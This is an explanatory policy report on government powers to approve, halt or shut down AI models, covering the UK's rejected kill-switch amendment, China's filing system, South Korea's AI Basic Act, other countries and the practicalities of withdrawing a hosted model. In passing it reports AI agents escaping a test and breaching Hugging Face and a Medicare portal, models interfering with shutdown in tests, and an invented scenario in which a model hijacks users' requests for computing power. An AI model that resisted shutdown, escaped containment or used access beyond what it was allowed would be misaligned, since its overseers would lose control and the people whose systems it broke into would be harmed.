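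Private groups are trying the same route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of four nonprofits. It cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for its penalties, but the older Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

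## Why did the UK government reject an emergency shutdown power?

In September 2026, the British government rejected an emergency power to shut down AI systems, mainly because a British order would do little about models that run abroad. It also objected that the bill that critics wanted to amend regulates organisations that provide essential services, not the companies that supply their software. Just over five weeks later, the government itself proposed powers over AI companies, but these seem to cover inspection and testing rather than shutdown.

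The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules on the computer systems behind services such as health, energy and drinking water. It also extends those rules to large data centres, which gave supporters of a shutdown power a chance to propose adding it to the bill.

### The Sobel amendment

Labour MP Alex Sobel drew up his amendment with a campaign group that worries about superintelligent AI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have let ministers make regulations empowering the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed".

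The Secretary of State could have used the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which meant having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
2. An AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

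A minister could have used the power only after a network had been compromised, even if no one had died. The jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model in June would not have qualified, because the researchers had only shown what the model could do.

The definition also had a gap, because an AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, had access to it. If a developer's unreleased model had escaped from a test and had attacked British hospitals, that would not have been an emergency under the clause, however much damage it did.

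The amendment combined a halt order with a duty to keep a shutdown capability, as the AI Kill Switch Act would in the United States. But Sobel put the duty on data centre operators instead of developers. Operators whose data centres train or run AI would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime.

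A data centre can cut the power without the developer's help. The duty on computing clusters in California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same advantage. But a data centre may also host hundreds of other customers, some of them hospitals or banks. Ministers could have ordered the operator to shut down only the AI system, but the operator would then have had to know which machines it was running on.

The Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials suspected that an operator was breaking the rules, the regulations could have let them close its premises or turn off its systems themselves. They would then have had to give the operator written notice and reasons, and tell it that it had the right to apply to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements,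 or ordered compensation.

These rights to notice and a court hearing applied only when officials stepped in. An operator that obeyed the minister's first order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court mainly considers whether a decision was lawful. That operator might therefore have had the most difficulty getting compensation, despite having the strongest claim to it.

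### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government's order against Fable. Sobel, who feared that Britain could not switch AI off, argued that the government can regulate data centres based in Britain, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, was worried instead that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services, and she cited the Fable order as an example.

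The Commons passed the bill that day without Sobel's clause. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the independent peer Baroness Kidron proposed a broader version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would have applied to data centres and to "AI providers", defined as anyone who made AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Providers would have needed the ability to carry out a shutdown, and failing to meet the requirements could have led to two years in prison.

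Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Under his clause, officials could have used the power only slightly later than that, because it kept Sobel's requirement that a network had already been compromised. The clause also had a drafting error that peers could easily have corrected, in which the right to notice and a court hearing referred to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on officials' powers to close premises.

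Kidron also proposed a "red lines" clause, under which certain AI products would have needed approval from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, before anyone could offer them in Britain. The provider would have had to show that its product was "not capable" of, among other things, evading human oversight, replicating itself in ways that put data at risk, or helping hostile states or other groups develop weapons of mass destruction to attack critical infrastructure.

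Like the stronger version of the precautionary principle, the clause required proof that developers could hardly give for a general-purpose model. Read literally, it might have kept most leading models out of Britain. Its scope was also unclear. It applied only to AI that counted as a "relevant digital service", and Kidron had proposed another amendment to find out whether that term included chatbots.

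Peers considered these clauses in Grand Committee, where an amendment passes only if nobody objects, so the government could stop them at that stage by objecting.

### The government's reasons

The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Nina Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) takes its title from a blunter form of the same argument, that systems created in the United States would still be there.

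Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of several British hospitals. Sobel's power could stop the agent if it runs in a London data centre. If it runs in Virginia, closing every data centre in Britain would leave it running and cut the hospitals off from services they need. Most of the leading models come from American companies, so the government had reason to think the agent would more likely be running in a place like Virginia. The power would therefore often be insufficient, but a minister would still want it for an agent running in London.

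Clement-Jones's version was a partial answer, because it would have made the provider responsible wherever its model ran. An American company with staff and customers in Britain might well have obeyed an order, but a company with neither could have ignored it, as DeepSeek tried to do in Italy.

The government also objected to the bill's design. The cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, argued that regulating AI vendors would not prevent hostile actors from misusing AI, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Cyber Bill Excludes AI Vendors Amid Rising Concerns*. She has a point about deliberate attackers, who can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but her argument is weaker for accidents, because the vendor is usually best placed to stop its own agent.

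Each objection is strongest against a different version of the amendment. Sobel's clause was within the bill's scope, since the bill regulates data centres, but it could not stop a model running abroad. Clement-Jones's clause could apply to foreign models, but only by regulating suppliers. A government that accepted both objections would have rejected any possible shutdown power in this bill.

Some supporters of the amendment thought it did not go far enough. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem, because reliance on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Civo would gain from a policy of buying British, but the Fable order had shown in June that the danger was real.

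If the main difficulty is that models run abroad, the obvious remedy is an international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A country that agreed to this principle would still need some domestic power to enforce it.

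### What the government proposed instead

By early September the government had tabled its own power to stop some uses of AI. If ministers thought that an electricity company's use of a supplier's product could threaten national security, they could order the company to stop using the product, disable it or remove it. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) calls these orders "vendor-related directions". An order would have to be necessary and proportionate, but ministers could issue one before anything had gone wrong.

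The amendment does not mention AI, but it covers any goods, services or facilities, whether the supplier is British or foreign. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier and the company using the product. They could skip the consultation, and keep the order secret, if national security required it.

A halt order against a customer would avoid the problem of foreign servers, because the company receiving it would be operating in Britain. But the model would keep running for everyone else, and the order would not help a hospital attacked by an AI system it had never used.

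The government could also require essential services to refer certain purchases to ministers, including planned purchases. If the regulations made buyers wait for an answer, they would come close to requiring approval for AI in power stations and hospitals.

On 19 October the government tabled a further clause on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

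Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the bill as giving ministers much broader powers. They could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and sanction those that refused. The bill could apply to foreign developers because of their British customers. If an energy company used a developer's model, or built something on its open-weight model, the developer could count as a "critical supplier".

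The two descriptions are compatible because a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide discretion in writing regulations. Smith opposes the clause, partly because she fears that developers will release fewer models in Britain. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. Those delays happened before the clause existed, so we cannot use them to estimate how much more delay it would cause.

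Neither Smith nor Telecompaper mentions a power to order a model off the market or shut it down. A company could face sanctions for refusing an inspection, but that is different from an order to stop. Ministers could still use what inspectors learned to justify telling essential services to stop using the product, which would halt its use only in those services.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it could stop |
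|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause | Operators of British data centres | A data centre, or a released AI system running in one |
| Clement-Jones's clause | Data centre operators and AI providers | The same, and a system running abroad if its provider obeyed |
| Kidron's red lines | AI providers | Release in Britain without the AI Security Institute's approval |
| Vendor-related directions | The organisation using a product | That organisation's use of the product |
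| October clause on AI incidents | AI companies, including foreign ones | Nothing directly |

The Lords were due to debate the bill on 26 October, at the last stage when they normally make substantial changes. Smith expected this to be the only real chance for either House to examine the new clause. The Commons must also accept the Lords' amendments before they can become law.

### What Britain can do without a new law

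The AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but only by agreement with developers. It has no statutory right to see a model, so a developer may refuse access, and it cannot block the release of a model that does badly in tests. Clement-Jones proposed giving it powers of inspection and enforcement.

Its access also depends on the US government, as the June order against Anthropic showed. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the UK government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By then the Institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

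Narayan puts the Institute's technical staff at more than 100, far more than the European Commission's model evaluation unit had when enforcement began. Britain has no power to act on what these experts find. The Commission can recall a model, but with fewer experts it may struggle to show that a recall is justified.

For now, ministers rely on persuasion. Narayan told developers on the same day that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No general British law on AI requires developers to follow this stopping condition. The government is also drawing up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

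Older laws give regulators some powers to halt AI. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as Italy's regulator did with ChatGPT. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that breaks the rules on online content. Neither power is designed to deal with a model that attacks infrastructure such as a power station.

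The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closer to a shutdown power. It allows the government to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or disruption of energy, water or health services. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so a minister could probably use them to order a British data centre to shut down an AI system. The government would first have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough, and the regulations would lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approved them. The government did not use the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

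Britain may therefore already have much of the legal authority that Sobel wanted for an extreme case, but it lacks the preparation his amendment would have required. An emergency regulation cannot ensure that equipment is installed or a shutdown rehearsed in advance, so the operators of a data centre ordered to shut down would have to work out how to do it during the attack.

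## How do China, South Korea and other countries control release and suspension?

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has something very close to a general power to keep dangerous AI systems from the public, which Britain's government lacks. A company must satisfy the CAC before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC mainly checks what the chatbot writes and looks much less at what a capable model could help someone do. South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop breaking the country's new AI law, but it has promised to hold back until at least January 2027. Japan, India and Australia have no such power aimed at AI, and Canada's attempt to create one lapsed.

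### What a Chinese company has to file

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older rules on online platforms, and officials read it broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

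The company submits its security assessment with an application form, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document translated by CSET, sets the pass marks. Staff must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

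The same document requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a second sample that it should answer. The second sample covers subjects such as Chinese history and ethnic groups, which an overcautious developer might block altogether. A national standard with similar tests replaced the document in November 2025.

The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews the application first and can run its own tests. The national office then decides. If a company's app only calls a model that has already completed this process, the company registers with the local office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals on 30 June were 988 and 598,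 according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the CAC was clearing about two national filings a day.

### Is a filing an approval?

The filing that Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires is not formally a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law lets only statutes and other high-ranking rules create licences, and the Interim Measures, which the CAC issued with six other ministries and agencies, rank too low to do so. Article 23 separately covers cases where another law requires a licence. The rules on algorithms to which Article 17 refers even let a company file within ten working days after it starts a service.

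Practice is much stricter. The CAC treats running an unfiled service as a violation, and it made unfiled services one of the first targets of a campaign against AI misuse that it began in April 2025. By June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, though not all of them for being unfiled. Live apps must also display the name of the model they use and the filing or registration number, so anyone can spot an app without a number.

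Large foreign companies go through the same process. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service in China to iPads and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). That suggests the CAC clears a service for particular settings and expects the company to contact it again when those settings change.

The filing therefore works as an approval requirement for public services. Calling it a filing rather than a licence mainly disadvantages the applicant. A Chinese authority that refuses a licence normally has to decide within 20 working days, give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision, but the Interim Measures include none of these protections. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies it turned down or how many gave up.

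### Suspending a service in China

Once a service is running, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. If users are doing something illegal with the service, the provider must take measures against them, ranging from a warning to ending their access.

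Article 21 gives the authorities their own power to halt a service. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to correct the problem. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses to make the correction or if the circumstances are serious. The Cybersecurity Law allows heavier penalties, including closing a website or revoking a business licence.

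Local officials use these powers on a small scale. In 2024 the internet office of a district in Chongqing found that an AI writing site had generated banned content. The office suspended the site's writing function for 15 days and told the company to improve its checks. The order was quick and narrow, and unlike the US order against Anthropic's Fable, it had an end date.

Under Article 20, the CAC asks other agencies to take "technical measures" against a service that operates from abroad, which in practice means blocking it. China therefore does not need the foreign company's cooperation, but a block does not affect the service's users in other countries.

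In the earlier example of a hosted model whose users are writing cyberattacks two weeks after release, Article 14 would require a Chinese provider to cut off or restrict the attackers and report them. As the text is written, officials could suspend the whole model only if the provider had broken the rules. A provider that dealt promptly with each attacker could argue that it had complied, even if new attackers kept appearing. But few Chinese companies would want to argue this with their regulator, so the power to suspend is probably broader in practice than on paper.

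### Banned content and dangerous capabilities

The 2024 requirements list 31 risks for the tests to cover, including inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and infringing privacy. Nearly all concern the model's output to an ordinary user. A separate passage tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for these dangers.

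A model could therefore pass every content test and still be good at breaking into computers, while a harmless model would fail if it answered questions about politics too freely. China's experience shows that a state can require general-purpose models to pass a test before release, and can do this for hundreds of models a year. It is weaker evidence that anyone can do the same for dangerous capabilities, because checking answers against a list of forbidden subjects is much easier than finding out what an expert could do with a model.

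The filing system also starts too late for some dangers. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If an unreleased model escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, the Interim Measures would not have covered it before the escape. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights for download counts as a "service", although anyone who later builds a public chatbot on those weights has to file.

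China's main cybersecurity standards committee released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. The framework treats misuse of open models and loss of control as growing risks, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), which adds that the Communist Party's focus on information content has not weakened. The framework gives technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It recommends circuit-breaker measures that would let people intervene and shut a system down in extreme situations.

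The framework's advice about a shutdown capability carries no penalty for developers that ignore it and gives no official the right to use the cut-off. It could still matter later, because the 2024 content requirements were not law either, and officials used them to judge filings. If a future standard made a working cut-off part of the security assessment, a company would need one before it could launch.

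On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

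Neither text gives an authority a new power, but the promise of faster legislation is a change. Earlier in the year, in a law review article on South Korea, the legal scholar Sangchul Park considered it unlikely that China would adopt the general AI law that a group of scholars proposed in 2024.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed a general law first, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires no approval before release. An earlier bill would have written the principle "allow first, regulate later" into the law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) recounts that the National Human Rights Commission objected in 2023 and the bill lapsed the next year.

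Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company reviews for itself, in advance, whether its system is "high-impact". The definition, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring and student assessment. Companies with high-impact systems need a risk management plan and human oversight. Developers of the largest models must separately assess and reduce risks and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The criteria for these models, listed in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, include more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and a potentially broad impact on basic rights.

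Article 40 contains the Act's power to halt. The ministry may investigate a company it suspects of breaching the duties on labelling, large-model safety or high-impact systems, and can enter premises and demand records. A parliamentary subcommittee added the investigation power at a single meeting in November 2024, Asia Economy reported, and some people worried the bill was moving too fast.

Lawyers differ in how they describe what the ministry can do after an investigation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes a narrower power. It says that once the ministry has confirmed a violation, it can order the business to halt the practices that break the Act. Park likewise ties corrective and suspension orders to non-compliance.

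The narrower reading fits the article better, because the article begins with an investigation of listed breaches. The two readings could lead to different outcomes if a developer had assessed its model's risks, reduced them as far as it could and reported everything to the ministry, but the model was still dangerous. The ministry could suspend the service on Cooley's reading, but on the narrower reading there would be no violation to stop. Article 82 of the EU AI Act closes this gap for high-risk systems.

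Another weakness, according to Park, is that most of the Act's duties protect "users", which under the ministry's rules include businesses that deploy a system. A hospital with a diagnostic program is therefore a user, while its patients are only people the program affects. A company could meet its duties to the hospital and still harm the patients without committing a clear breach that the ministry could act on.

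An older South Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets agency heads request an emergency shutdown even if no breach has occurred, but companies are not required to have installed the means to carry one out.

### A year without enforcement

The maximum fine for defying an order under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about $21,000. A foreign company fined for ignoring an order may also have to appoint a representative in South Korea, which would give the ministry a local contact.

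The ministry is hardly using these powers for now. It has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines unless there is serious social harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period also covers corrective orders. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry can still act in the most serious cases, but it will seldom look for violations before someone is harmed.

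The privacy regulator has been more active. In February 2025 it announced a suspension of new downloads of DeepSeek's app over possible breaches of data protection law. People who already had the app could keep using it.

Further changes are likely. On 6 November 2026 South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation.

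### Canada and Brazil

South Korea took the term "high-impact" from a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but did not adopt the bill's most direct power to halt AI systems. The bill would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could have made this order even if no one had broken a rule. The government could have filed the order with the Federal Court and enforced it like a judgment.

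The power depended on later regulations to define which systems were high-impact, and it would not have covered a danger that was serious but not imminent. Critics also disliked that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would have regulated it, as now happens in South Korea. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would let an authority suspend the development, supply or operation of a system as a penalty, in whole or in part, temporarily or permanently. This is broader than the European Commission's power over general-purpose models because "development" could include training. The bill also allows preventive measures before a case ends if the authority has good reason to fear harm that would be difficult to repair. Brazil's data protection authority used a similar power against Meta in 2024, but the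 bill would not require finding a problem with personal data.

The Senate approved the bill in December 2024. It was still before the Chamber of Deputies when Park wrote in 2026.

### India and Japan

India briefly asked for approval before release. On 1 March 2024, its electronics and IT ministry sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were "under-tested" or unreliable. The advisory did not define either term, set a test or give a timeline for decisions. Start-ups protested, and a minister said the requirement was meant for large platforms.

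Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and let platforms offer such models if they labelled the output as possibly unreliable. The reversal is weak evidence about whether approval requirements work, because the ministry never set up an approval process. It had no clear statutory basis for refusing a model and no procedure for reviewing one. The CAC had at least an outline of both when its filing system began.

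India has since decided against a general AI law for now. According to its November 2025 guidelines, which Park quotes, existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can deal with the risks as the government now assesses them. The government prefers to have sector regulators govern uses of AI and not to regulate the underlying technology.

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but its purpose is to promote the technology. Park describes it as relying on government guidance, cooperation and international norms instead of regulation and penalties. The government can investigate harm to people's rights and advise companies. In January 2026, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve the chatbot's safeguards.

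A request can be enough for a company that values its Japanese customers and its reputation. Japan would be in a weaker position against a developer that cared about neither, and its AI law provides no further step if the developer refuses.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia also decided to rely on existing law. The government consulted on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, but set them aside in its National AI Plan in December 2025. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

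The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A power to halt the agent would not have helped during the three months when ministers did not know about the breach. Australia would first have needed a rule requiring OpenAI to report it quickly, like the one the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States.

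Australia's existing powers are poorly suited to stopping an AI model. The online safety regulator can ask the Federal Court to order a service to close, but only after repeated breaches of rules that mostly concern harmful content. During a serious cyberattack, ministers can direct the operator of critical infrastructure to protect its systems, but that could cut an AI agent off from one target and still let it try others. By November the government was planning tougher rules, but it could not yet order an AI developer to stop a model.

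### Every jurisdiction compared

The table covers rules written for AI and general powers that could stop a whole model. It leaves out bans on particular uses and laws on personal data, online content and products such as cars. Authorities almost everywhere can use these to halt some AI.

| Jurisdiction | Approval requirement | Halt order | Duty to stop | Shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
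| European Union | In force for live facial recognition by police; outside assessment of some biometric systems from December 2027 | In force, including for general-purpose models | From December 2027, for high-risk systems | From December 2027, for high-risk systems |
| United States, federal | Absent as a general rule; a 2024 bill expired | In force only through export controls, on a doubtful legal basis; proposed in two bills | Absent | Proposed |
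| California, New York and Illinois | Absent | Absent from the AI laws; possible through a court under California's general law | Absent, unless a developer's own framework contains one | Absent; vetoed in California in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Absent; proposed in the House of Lords | Possible under general emergency law; proposed against organisations that use a product | Absent | Absent; the government rejected it in September 2026 |
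| China | In force in practice, for public generative services | In force, normally after a breach | In force, for illegal content and illegal use | Absent as a duty; recommended since 2025 |
| South Korea | Absent | In force after a breach, but mostly deferred until 2027; emergency requests under an older law | Absent | Absent as a duty; the minister can recommend it |
| Japan | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
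| Brazil | Absent | Proposed | Absent as a general duty | Absent as a general duty |
| Canada | Absent | Absent; the proposal lapsed in January 2025 | Absent | Absent |
| India | Absent; requested in March 2024 and dropped two weeks later | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Australia | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

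## Can a halt order be carried out?

Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within hours of the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. It could do this because it controlled access to both models and could cut them off while its other models kept running. A halt order works only if the authority can reach someone who controls every running copy of the model. The British government doubted it could do this for models that run abroad. The order also does no good if people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere the next day.

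Lawmakers want AI kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that nobody has made clear what these would shut off. An order to halt "the model" could refer to the public service, the copies running on servers, or the file containing the weights. A company can shut down the public service without stopping the copies or deleting the file.

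### Switching off a hosted model

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The easiest step is for the company to end access by rejecting requests from its users and from other companies' software. But an agent already working on a long task may carry on without further requests. To stop inference, the company must also end the processes on its servers and cancel any tasks waiting to start.

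Partner companies may hold their own copies of a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to record who can use a model, by what means, and where each copy runs. It also recommends contracts that oblige partners to carry out the developer's decision to restrict a model. Without such records, a company could try in good faith to obey a halt order and still leave copies running. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the controls should work from the servers without depending on the model's behavior.

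The company can then send its users' requests to an earlier model, so most customers get worse service instead of none. If the earlier model has the same fault, the company has to withdraw that one too. Even a safe replacement can break a customer's software. For example, requests that contain long documents will fail if the older model can read only short ones.

Customers whose work affects people's safety need to arrange a backup in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest ordinary software, human staff, or continued access for a short list of approved customers. Continued access is risky when the danger comes from hackers, who can break into an approved customer's account. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the company cuts off all customers for that reason.

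The company should keep the weights so that investigators can study what went wrong and the company can restore the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. But somebody could steal or restart a stored model, so the company has to store the weights where very few people can access them.

Anyone can check that a public service has closed by sending it a request. Proving that the model is no longer running anywhere is much harder, because the same chips will probably be running the company's other models. Electricity use would show that the chips were busy but might not reveal which model they were running. An inspector would need the server logs and some way to tell whether they were complete.

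### Models still running inside the company

An order that ends only public access leaves the developer's staff free to use the model. The June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones.

This gap matters most when the model itself is the danger. Closing ChatGPT, for example, would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. An effective order would have had to cover inference wherever it took place, and somebody would have had to know the attack was happening.

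A complete internal halt would also stop the researchers who need to run the model to find the fault. An order could let a few of them continue on isolated computers, but an inspector would then have to check that the exception stayed small.

### Steps short of a shutdown

The idea of a graduated response to a dangerous model comes largely from O'Brien and colleagues, who adapted it from the way companies handle cyberattacks. They were concerned with dangers that appear only after release, for example because users find new ways to extend what a model can do. A "deployment correction" is any restriction that the developer then places on the model, and they describe five types:

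| Type of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an attacker's account, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Limit abilities | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop an agent from setting itself new tasks |
| Limit purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off the model's access to the web |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it |

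Another of their scenarios begins at 1 a.m., when about 15 percent of a model's answers stop matching the questions. Complaints pass the company's preset limit of 3 percent, and access ends automatically for everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down, as the company's plan allows. The team later discovers that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power.

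The team could act before it knew the cause because the company had already decided who could order a shutdown. The company also needed contracts that let it interrupt the service. If a contract guarantees that a model will be available nearly all the time, the developer is under pressure to restore the model too early.

Competition creates similar pressure, since a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one. O'Brien and colleagues mention a remedy from shipping, where companies form clubs to share large losses. A club of AI developers could cover part of the losses of a member that had to withdraw a model.

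Developers and lawmakers now use much of this approach, though they may not have taken it from the 2023 paper. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made deployment corrections one layer in a wider set of defences. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent's activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. The company wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems, according to Axios. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to carry out some of these corrections.

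The deal that ended the June halt used two of the five types. Anthropic added a filter to Fable and at first restored Mythos only to approved organisations. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, takes the deal as proof that the government had narrower options than a full shutdown. This is convincing for Mythos, which already had only a small group of users, but less so for Fable, because Anthropic trained the new filter after the order. On 12 June, the company could have offered only a weaker filter or a promise to build a better one.

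### When people depend on the model

According to Maldonado, British legislators noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. The model had been available for three days.

A halt usually becomes more harmful as a model gets older. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early withdrawals. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The researchers worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many customers have built into their own products. Regulators may become more reluctant to order a withdrawal for the same reason.

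Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the service ends at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the same time the June order reached Anthropic. The nurses who used to do the sorting may have gone home or moved to other jobs. If the hospital also has a contract with a second AI company, it can switch to that company's model. But if both models have the same flaw and the authority halts both, the hospital will need a procedure for sorting patients without AI and staff who have practised it.

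Maldonado expects customers to respond to the June halt by dividing their work among several suppliers and hesitating to connect the best American models to critical systems. She calls this a tax on productivity. These precautions do reduce productivity, but they also make it safer to order a halt. An official who knows that hospitals cannot cope without a model may leave it running even when it is dangerous.

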